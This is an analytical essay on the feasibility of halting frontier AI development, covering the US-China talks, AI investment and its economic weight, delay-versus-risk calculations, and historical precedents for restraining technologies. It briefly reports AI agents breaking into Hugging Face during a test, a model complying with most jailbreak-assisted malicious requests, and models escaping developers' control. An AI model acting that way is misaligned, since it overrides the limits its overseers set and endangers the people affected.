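As with the companies, the required trust falls as the danger rises. If the government in the example put the chance of disaster from its own project at 50% instead of 10%, it would need to be only 50% sure of China. The argument is therefore much less persuasive to leaders who think they can manage the danger than to those who already think racing would probably end badly. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this when they name political will, rather than technical means, as the main barrier to an agreement.

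Their optimism about checking an agreement on superintelligence also rests on the view that a project to build it would be distinct from ordinary commercial AI. They think arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because nobody can easily separate its military and civilian uses. Since 2024, the distinction between superintelligence projects and commercial AI has also become harder to draw. In 2026, the companies closest to superintelligence are selling their frontier models to millions of customers and using the same models to build the next ones.

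### The case for leading first

Anthropic describes an "ongoing contest for advantage" and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore only partly applies to its position, since a country can want a lead without expecting one decisive victory. Anthropic gives three main reasons for wanting a lead.

One argument is that the country with the best models will shape the rules for everyone, so it should not be a country that uses AI for censorship and surveillance. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit.

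Advanced AI also has military and security benefits. Anthropic gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure.

The third reason bears most directly on a halt. Anthropic thinks a neck-and-neck race makes safety harder, because companies rush out their products and governments hesitate to regulate. It also thinks talks with China go best when the United States is well ahead. It points to weaker safety practices in China, where only 3 of 13 top laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. The US government's AI testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used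 a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested alongside it.

In ChinAI's reply to Anthropic, Ding first mocks forecasts in which transformative AI is always two years away. He also doubts Anthropic's expectation that armies could put new AI abilities to use within weeks. Electricity took decades to transform militaries, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a year or two matters much less, and the long-run harm from chip controls matters more, because they push China to build a supply chain that future controls could not affect.

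Ding's mockery looks less fair now than it did in May, because Amodei says AI has advanced much faster since the summer. Even at the time, a reader of the newsletter objected that Ding was too dismissive of recursive self-improvement. Ding's evidence about diffusion is stronger, because it concerns how slowly organisations change, and they may stay slow even when the technology advances quickly. But a halt is mainly meant to address what a frontier model could do in its developers' hands or out of their control, and both dangers could arise before the rest of the economy reorganises.

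Ding also doubts that a large American lead would be safer. He cites a mathematical model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which additional competitors sometimes increase the danger and sometimes reduce it. He points out that stricter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China, particularly if governments later wanted to use devices built into the chips to verify an agreement. He accepts that the controls might still be justified, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge this drawback.

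Anthropic's May paper is compatible with Amodei's call for pacing, since a country with a longer lead can slow down for longer without falling behind. However, American companies are only a few months apart, so one that slowed down would lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese company overtook it. A two-year national lead would help only if the government or the companies first dealt with competition among American companies.

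A deeper disagreement concerns how China would respond to a growing American lead. Anthropic imagines an "overwhelming AI advantage" that deters China from aggression, while Katzke and Futerman expect the prospect of such an advantage to provoke an attack. China has never faced this situation, so the evidence for either view is indirect, and a policy of widening the lead as far as possible relies on Anthropic being right.

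### The talks so far

The two governments have been discussing limits on AI since before the race reached its current speed. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to verify compliance and did not restrict either country's development of AI.

AI returned to the US-China agenda under Trump. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the two leaders with making dialogue on AI more pragmatic. Many Chinese commentators were more suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported that by July, state media and others were attributing Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, and predicting that further American curbs would only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient.

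Officials from both sides discussed AI during trade talks in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the summit that followed, the two presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

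The White House and China's State Council each published an account, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the key passages together. The passages match closely except in two places. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text announces an "AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in" November.

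The American title uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, so it does not mean that the two countries had opened talks about AI that greatly exceeds human ability. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China's release, summarised in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The release also says that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

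Neither government published a binding limit. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. Those gaps remained on 17 November, when EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

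Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed to establish such guardrails. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. It is unclear whether that conversation counts as the dialogue's November exchange or officials also held a separate session.

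The most specific result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He described the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first wording would bar a drone from choosing its own target, but the last would allow it if a person had launched the operation. An American official's remarks in a television interview are a weak basis for a rule, especially when they leave unclear what it forbids.

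### What the two governments will accept

The Trump administration has been fairly clear about how far it will cooperate with China on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump agreed to the incident channel at that summit but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

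China has spoken more warmly about the talks but less specifically about limits. In September it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). That wording suggests that Beijing wants cooperation to support AI development, or at least does not want to present it as a way to slow development.

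A halt would require both governments to give up something they have just said they want to keep. Neither has offered to limit training runs, research or data centre construction, and the United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting. An agreed halt therefore looks unlikely in the near future.

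The record is better for narrow limits on use. In two years the presidents have moved from agreeing on human control over nuclear weapons to agreeing, if Bessent's account is right, on human involvement in major military operations generally. Both limits are easy to accept because neither government wants a machine to start a war, and preventing that doesn't require them to slow their laboratories. Bessent made the same point when he said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Agreement on these limits does not mean that the same governments would accept a red line on what AI is able to do, since that could lose them the lead they are competing for.

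The incident channel could matter more than its vague terms suggest. In the trust dilemma, a government holds back when it believes that racing is dangerous and that its rival agrees. Candid warnings about models that had escaped their developers' control would give each side evidence on both points. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, and then admit to some embarrassing ones. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

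## The money and benefits that depend on continued development

Even if the companies trusted one another and the United States trusted China, a halt would be expensive. People who oppose one on economic grounds usually argue that investors have committed too much capital to stop now, that governments and savers depend on the returns, and that delay would result in more deaths and less prosperity.

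### The sums involved

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, which Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts at nearly three times the level of two years ago. The totals include other projects, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI data centres account for most of the growth.

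*The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) estimates, partly from forecasts, that AI investment will average 1.9% of US GDP a year from 2022 to 2029, compared with 2.3% for railways from 1865 to 1890.

Even these companies' profits cannot cover all of it. Technology firms had issued $296 billion of investment-grade bonds this year by 12 October, according to a Bloomberg analysis summarised in 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026). The five biggest builders have also promised to spend more than $3 trillion in the coming years on leases, buildings, energy and equipment, as the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية reported in *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

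Estimates of how much of the stock market depends on AI vary with which companies are counted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026) counts eight large firms, which make up more than a third of the S&P 500 index of big American companies. Bianco's *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (2026) counts 41, including eight utilities, and puts their share at 48.68%. Both lists include companies that would still be valuable without AI, such as Apple, so the market depends on AI less than these figures suggest. In July, Axios put the share at roughly 40% and reported that a record third of US wealth was in the same shares. Many of the owners never chose to invest in AI. Bloomberg examined more than 70 pension funds and found that about 44% of their shareholdings, or $610 billion, was in technology.

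Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the largest public offering on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

### AI's share of economic growth

The investment firm Apollo calculates in *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to US growth over three quarters, out of a total of about 2%. That share overstates how much growth a halt would remove, because much of the spending goes on imported chips and computers, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that these imports roughly cancelled out AI investment's contribution to growth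 in the third quarter. Much of the direct loss from a collapse in AI investment would therefore fall on the countries that export the hardware.

AI investment also uses workers and materials that other businesses want. Baker (2026) points out in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of last year, and that builders in several regions cannot find workers. A halt would free some workers, though probably not quickly enough to prevent a slump.

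The larger danger to the economy probably comes from a fall in share prices, because people spend more when their investments rise and less when they fall. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI's effect on share prices added 0.4 percentage points to US consumer spending growth over the past year, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak*. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026) modelled falls of 25, 35 and 50% in the S&P 500 for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and projected declines in consumption that were large by historical standards.

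So the second claim is partly right. A sudden halt could well cause a recession, but the usual growth figures overstate how much the American economy depends on AI.

### What a halt would take away

If frontier training were halted, today's models would stay in use and their owners could keep selling them. Demand already exists, and Alphabet and Microsoft both reported strong growth in their cloud businesses in October (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). But the halt would eliminate the income that investors expect from better models.

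| Source of income | Under a halt on frontier training | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Present customers of today's models | Continues, perhaps at lower prices | AI companies, if rivals catch up |
| New customers for today's models | Continues | Few people |
| Better models | Stops | Shareholders in AI companies |
| Equipment for training them | Shrinks | Chipmakers, builders, power companies and their lenders |

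Anthropic's share price gives a rough idea of how much of the company's value depends on growth. Its first-day value was about 27 times its annualised August revenue of $65 billion. If that revenue never grew, the company kept 40% of it as profit once it stopped paying for training, and investors paid 20 times profits for the shares, Anthropic would be worth $520 billion, or 30% of its first-day value. These inputs are illustrative, but with any ordinary ones, most of the price depends on expected growth.

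Some of that growth does not require better models. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, says mainstream American companies do not need the latest model and will not pay for it. He also finds no financial payoff from AI outside the technology industry so far. If he is right, much of the unrealised value lies in learning to use existing models well, which could continue during a halt. But a halt would let cheaper rivals catch up with the leaders, which would benefit customers through lower prices but hurt shareholders.

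A halt that also covered chip production or data centres would cost far more, and last month's fall in share prices showed this on a small scale. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, investors began to fear that newly elected Democrats would restrict data centres. The S&P 500 fell 4.36%, and US shares lost roughly $3 trillion in a day (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). The chipmakers AMD and Micron each lost about 15%, and South Korea's main index fell more than 5%.

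The vote was not the only cause. Mawson (2026), in *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms*, notes that chip shares worldwide had already fallen 20% from their peak before the vote, and that some technology companies had just reported weak earnings. Still, if the prospect of local limits on construction can contribute to such a fall, an announced global halt would presumably cause a much bigger one.

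Short pauses seem to frighten investors less. Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of its IPO. By 4 December, four days after Amodei announced the six-week training delay, they stood about 45% above the offer price. Other news may explain the rise, but the delay seems unlikely to have badly damaged the company.

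### The cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence will lead to more deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might develop cures for both.

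His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without it. If they survive the launch, he assumes they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, average remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 when x is below about 97%.

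That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. The formula also counts only people already alive, and assumes that a small chance of an enormously long life is a fair trade for a normal one. Bostrom adds models that drop the second assumption, and their results support more caution.

Few people propose never building superintelligence under any conditions, so the practical question is how long to wait. A small calculation shows what the answer turns on. The 170,000 daily deaths come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would either save everyone still alive or kill them all. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, q the risk after a delay, and D the share of today's people who die while waiting. Going ahead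 saves a share 1 − p of them on average, while waiting saves (1 − D)(1 − q). Waiting is better when

p − q > (1 − p) × D / (1 − D).

| Risk if built now | Reduction needed to justify one year's delay | Reduction needed to justify ten years' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | Impossible (8 points) |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 7.3 points |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 4.1 points |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept a year's delay if it brings the risk below about 9.3%. A ten-year delay would have to bring it below 2.7%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should refuse to wait ten years, however much safety researchers achieve. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, a pause of that length is well worth it at any of the higher risk estimates. But by this calculation, a delay is never worth it if it achieves nothing or sends the work to less careful developers.

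A delay is also easier to justify if future people count, because extinction would prevent them from ever existing, while a delay would only postpone their lives. If the risk of extinction is 10% and future people matter nine times as much in total as everyone alive today, the reduction in risk needed to justify a one-year delay falls from 0.68 percentage points to about 0.07. Most people who give great weight to future generations will therefore accept long delays for small gains in safety.

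Bostrom leaves future generations out on purpose. In the discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the forum version of his paper, he says that he would not endorse the stance he analyses, all things considered. A critic there predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration anyway. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, already reads it as accelerationist and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a figure much lower than 97%. It finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though selfish actors should accept higher risks.

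When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, he finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. He often favors moving quickly until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, then pausing before they deploy it, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system. This plan requires the system to be harmless while they study it, but danger can begin before deployment, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The plan also requires developers to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping.

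Bostrom allows that less advanced AI might produce some of the medical breakthroughs, in which case people could wait longer for the rest. Under a halt on frontier training, researchers could still pursue those breakthroughs by using existing models and building specialised medical ones.

### Whether sunk investment makes stopping impossible

Money already spent on data centres is no reason to continue development, because stopping would not recover it. What the buildings and chips can still earn does matter, and many of them could serve users of existing models. The $3 trillion in future commitments is different because somebody still has to pay it. If a halt left capacity unused, either the technology companies would pay for capacity they weren't using, or their landlords, suppliers and lenders would take the loss.

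Governments have destroyed large investments before:

- **Shoreham.** A utility on Long Island spent about $6 billion on a nuclear power station. Local officials decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely, and the company agreed in 1989 to close the finished plant before it had ever sold power commercially. Its customers paid most of the bill.
- **German nuclear power.** After the Fukushima accident in 2011 Germany ordered all its reactors to close. The last shut in 2023, and the government paid the operators about €2.4 billion in compensation.
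- **Chinese tutoring.** In 2021 China banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects. The largest listed firms lost most of their market value within days.

The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals also cost manufacturers money, though they had substitutes to sell. These cases show that stopping is possible despite sunk investment, but the sums were small compared with AI spending. The four largest AI builders now spend as much every three days or so as the Shoreham nuclear plant cost, before adjusting for inflation.

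Carlsmith points out that governments already make nuclear operators and airlines meet strict safety standards. He thinks it reasonable to hold a company that might kill everyone to standards at least as strict.

The main obstacle to a halt is political. AI companies, chipmakers and their lenders would lose a great deal at once and could pay for lobbying against it, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster would be spread across the whole world. Opponents could also win sympathy by pointing to pension savers' losses. Compensation might reduce the resistance, as it did in Germany, but no government could afford to pay shareholders for all the growth they were hoping for.

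### Voters and data centres

Those companies also face a hostile public. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. A poll the same year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe. The boom has done little to reassure people. In October, *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) identified stock investors as the only group wholly benefiting from it.

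The midterms gave that mood some political weight. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to slow data-centre construction and passed most of them. The bank UBS estimates that construction pauses now threaten about 30% of the American data-centre capacity due to open in 2028.

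People can oppose data centres without supporting a halt. A voter may object to the building next door and be happy to use a model that runs somewhere else, and a company that cannot build in Ohio can look for a site abroad. Local limits would also slow both the training of new models and the running of existing ones, which is close to the opposite of what most supporters of a halt want. But the votes show that politics can still constrain the industry despite the large investments in it, since many of the people who passed these measures have pensions invested in AI.

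## Technologies that were restrained, and technologies that were not

People have limited profitable technologies before, sometimes for decades. Supporters of halting AI development point to the limits on human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals, while opponents point to the Soviet Union, which signed a ban on biological weapons and secretly built a huge programme to make them.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues that restraint of technology is common. She lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that have advanced far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. For instance, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. She concludes that the economic forces behind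 technology are weaker than most people think.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three detailed cases, including geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). Geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most research on it. The group's main doubt about its cases is whether anyone developing these technologies could have collected the money they were worth. Nobody could charge the whole world for a cooler climate, while AI companies already have millions of paying customers.

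Lists of unbuilt technologies have other problems. Abandoned projects leave few records, which makes restraint look rarer than it was, but counting projects that ended because they worked badly makes it look more common. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered aircraft in 1961 after spending about $1 billion, partly because missiles could do the same job. Open agreements to limit a technology are more informative because the records show what people agreed to and whether they kept to it.

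### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so altered bacteria that escaped the lab might spread. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They admitted acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists had not tried to police themselves like this since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

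The moratorium was voluntary, had no inspectors, and lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recorded their decision that most of the work should resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. A few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits.

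The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these conclusions into detailed guidelines in July 1976. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that European molecular biologists helped shape the rules on both continents. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists all observed the moratorium, and that no American law on the subject ever passed. The NIH didn't need one, because it funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw the money. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the guidelines allowed for changes as researchers learned more.

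Commercial interest strained the rules almost at once. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Both named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter asking for restraint. In early 1977, a San Francisco researcher racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His team discovered the breach on 4 February and kept working with the results, though it eventually destroyed them. Boyer's new company, Genentech, legally avoided the guidelines' strict rules on natural human DNA by having chemists build an artificial insulin gene.

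This is a good precedent for supporters of a pause, since a whole profession stopped some promising work before anyone had been hurt. But most of the profession depended on one funder, and the scientists gave up only a few experiments for a few months. Commercial competition among AI companies is already much further along than it was among biologists in 1977. When the 2023 open letter called for a pause of similar length, no leading developer agreed to it.

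### The Biological Weapons Convention

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that a second limit on biology, this one set by governments, took effect within a month of Asilomar. This was the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty.

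Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* how the Biological Weapons Convention became so weak. Britain's draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its weapons programme. It grew to 40–50 facilities, some of which could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

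The motive for the Soviet program was partly scientific. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says that Soviet biology was backward at the time and that its leading scientists promised new weapons in order to bring genetic engineering into the country. They wanted the same techniques that worried the scientists behind the 1974 moratorium. The claim that everyone observed the moratorium is hard to confirm, because the organisers of Asilomar had kept military uses off the agenda and no outsider could visit Soviet military laboratories.

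Western governments had no proof of the programme until October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow to close it as many as fifteen times in just over a year. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and agreed to let foreigners into the military laboratories, but talks on the visits collapsed in 1996.

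The dispute over Russia's biological weapons has never ended. The Washington Times (2025) reported the US government's finding that Russia still has an offensive programme, which "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one. Governments are also still negotiating how to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported after an August session that negotiators had five days of talks left to finish recommendations for a 2027 review conference.

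For a while after 1969, American intelligence used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. Leitenberg doubts that this affected Soviet decisions, but it was an avoidable mistake, because a country that keeps an agreement also has to convince its rival that it is doing so.

The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest case for opponents of a halt, because it cheated on a huge scale for nearly two decades before anyone could prove it. Even so, the cheating achieved little. By 1990 the Soviet stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains of bacteria and viruses, and its delivery systems could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. The United States and Britain had also kept nuclear weapons, so being deceived did not leave them defenceless. A country that kept to an AI halt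 while its rival secretly built superintelligence might have no other defence.

### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American delegate to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the American ones destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

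The Baruch Plan is the closest of these precedents to a global halt, and it failed largely because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about which steps should come first. The United States was ahead and wanted controls in place before it gave up its nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union feared that controls would keep it behind. The United States and China could have the same disagreement about AI.

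Governments then tried smaller limits. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The three governments could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need, so they left underground tests out of the treaty and continued them for decades. France and China never signed, but France stopped testing in the atmosphere after 1974 and China after 1980.

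The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the others promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear material. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. Of those eight, China and India later tested one, most experts believe Israel has an arsenal, and South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not among the eight, also have nuclear weapons, bringing today's total to nine countries.

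The treaty has had serious failures. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme until after the Gulf War of 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But most of the thirty or so countries that considered building nuclear weapons gave up the idea, many because an American or Soviet alliance offered them protection.

Supporters of a halt can fairly cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as lasting restraint of a technology with enormous military value, but the countries it restrained were those without nuclear weapons. Global arsenals grew from roughly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature to about 70,000 in 1986. A similar AI treaty would keep out new developers while letting the leading ones continue, so it would not reduce the main danger if that comes from the most advanced laboratories.

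### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. When scientists found that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight, governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use. In 1990 they decided to phase out the chemicals completely. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

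The Montreal Protocol's designers gave countries financial reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and rich countries paid for poorer ones to change their factories. Governments report their own production, but scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards.

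The ban on CFCs is the most successful full ban of the six, and it overcame an established private industry. But customers still got refrigerators, and manufacturers could sell the replacement chemicals. Frontier AI companies would have no similar substitute for better models. AI training also leaves no trace in the atmosphere for outsiders to sample.

### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had widely used them. The ban came into force in 1998. It has no inspection system, and it allows lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or damage sensors. Blinding someone by accident with one of these lasers does not violate the ban.

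No army is known to have adopted blinding lasers on a large scale since. Supporters of red lines can point out that governments acted before a disaster and that the limit has lasted for a generation. But the limit was easy to accept because armies had many other ways to disable an enemy. The agreement that Trump and Xi reportedly made in Shenzhen on human involvement in military operations looks similar.

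A ban based on what a weapon is designed for would work less well for AI capabilities. Engineers design a blinding laser for one purpose, but a developer can train a model to write software and find that it can also attack software.

### Heritable genome editing

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, introduced in 2012, made it much easier to change the DNA of human embryos. Any child born from an edited embryo could pass the changes on. Scientists meeting in Washington in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. *Trust in Science* points out that they followed much the same steps as the biologists of the 1970s, from informal talks to a published appeal and then a conference.

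In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines forbade the practice, and investigators found that he had forged ethics documents. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China then made the practice a specific crime.

Grace counts heritable genome editing among the valuable technologies that countries have barely pursued, even without a global treaty. The norm against it survived He Jiankui's breach. Scientists around the world condemned him, and no wave of imitators followed. But the norm may now be weakening, since at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced research on editing embryos in 2025.

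He Jiankui needed only a small team to create gene-edited babies, and nobody stopped him before the births. The harm was limited to three children and perhaps their descendants, so the world could absorb one failure. AI Impacts warns that the world may not be able to absorb one with AI. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a rule on AI could work as well as the rules on nuclear power and still fail badly.

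### Comparing the cases

The entries below are rough judgements. The nuclear test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty have separate rows because they limited different things.

| Case | Gain to a cheat | Visibility of cheating | Capable actors | Substitutes | What was limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Modest: scientific credit, later patents | Low until publication | Dozens of laboratories | Safer experiments | Two types of experiment |
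| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Very low | Dozens of countries | Nuclear and conventional weapons | A class of weapons, but not research |
| Nuclear tests above ground | Small | Very high | A few countries | Underground tests | One way of testing |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Very large | Fairly high | A few dozen countries | Protection by an ally | New owners |
| CFCs | Small: cheaper production | High | Many manufacturers | Good | A group of chemicals |
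| Blinding lasers | Small | Low until use | Advanced armies | Many other weapons | One type of weapon |
| Heritable editing | Fame, perhaps profit | Low until birth | Many laboratories | Embryo screening | One use |
| Halt on frontier AI | Possibly enormous | High for large training runs, low for research | A few companies now, more later | Existing and specialised AI | The most valuable work in a field |

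Restraint worked best where cheating brought little gain or was easy to see. Cheating was hardest to see under the Biological Weapons Convention, which also suffered the worst violation. The spread of nuclear weapons is the only case in which cheating offered a very large gain. Restraint there needed inspections, alliances and pressure from two superpowers, and it still failed several times. A halt on frontier AI would need at least that much support. However, six cases are too few to show which feature matters most, because several features usually change together.

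The incentive to cheat on an AI halt also depends on what the potential cheater believes about the risk. Grace argues that nobody has an economic reason to build a type of AI that would probably destroy everyone, including its makers. Most of the older cases lacked this deterrent. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which people gave up a benefit because of harm that would not directly affect them. A government that believed in extinction risk would also have a selfish reason to keep a halt, but one that trusted its own engineers to control the system would still expect an enormous gain from building it.

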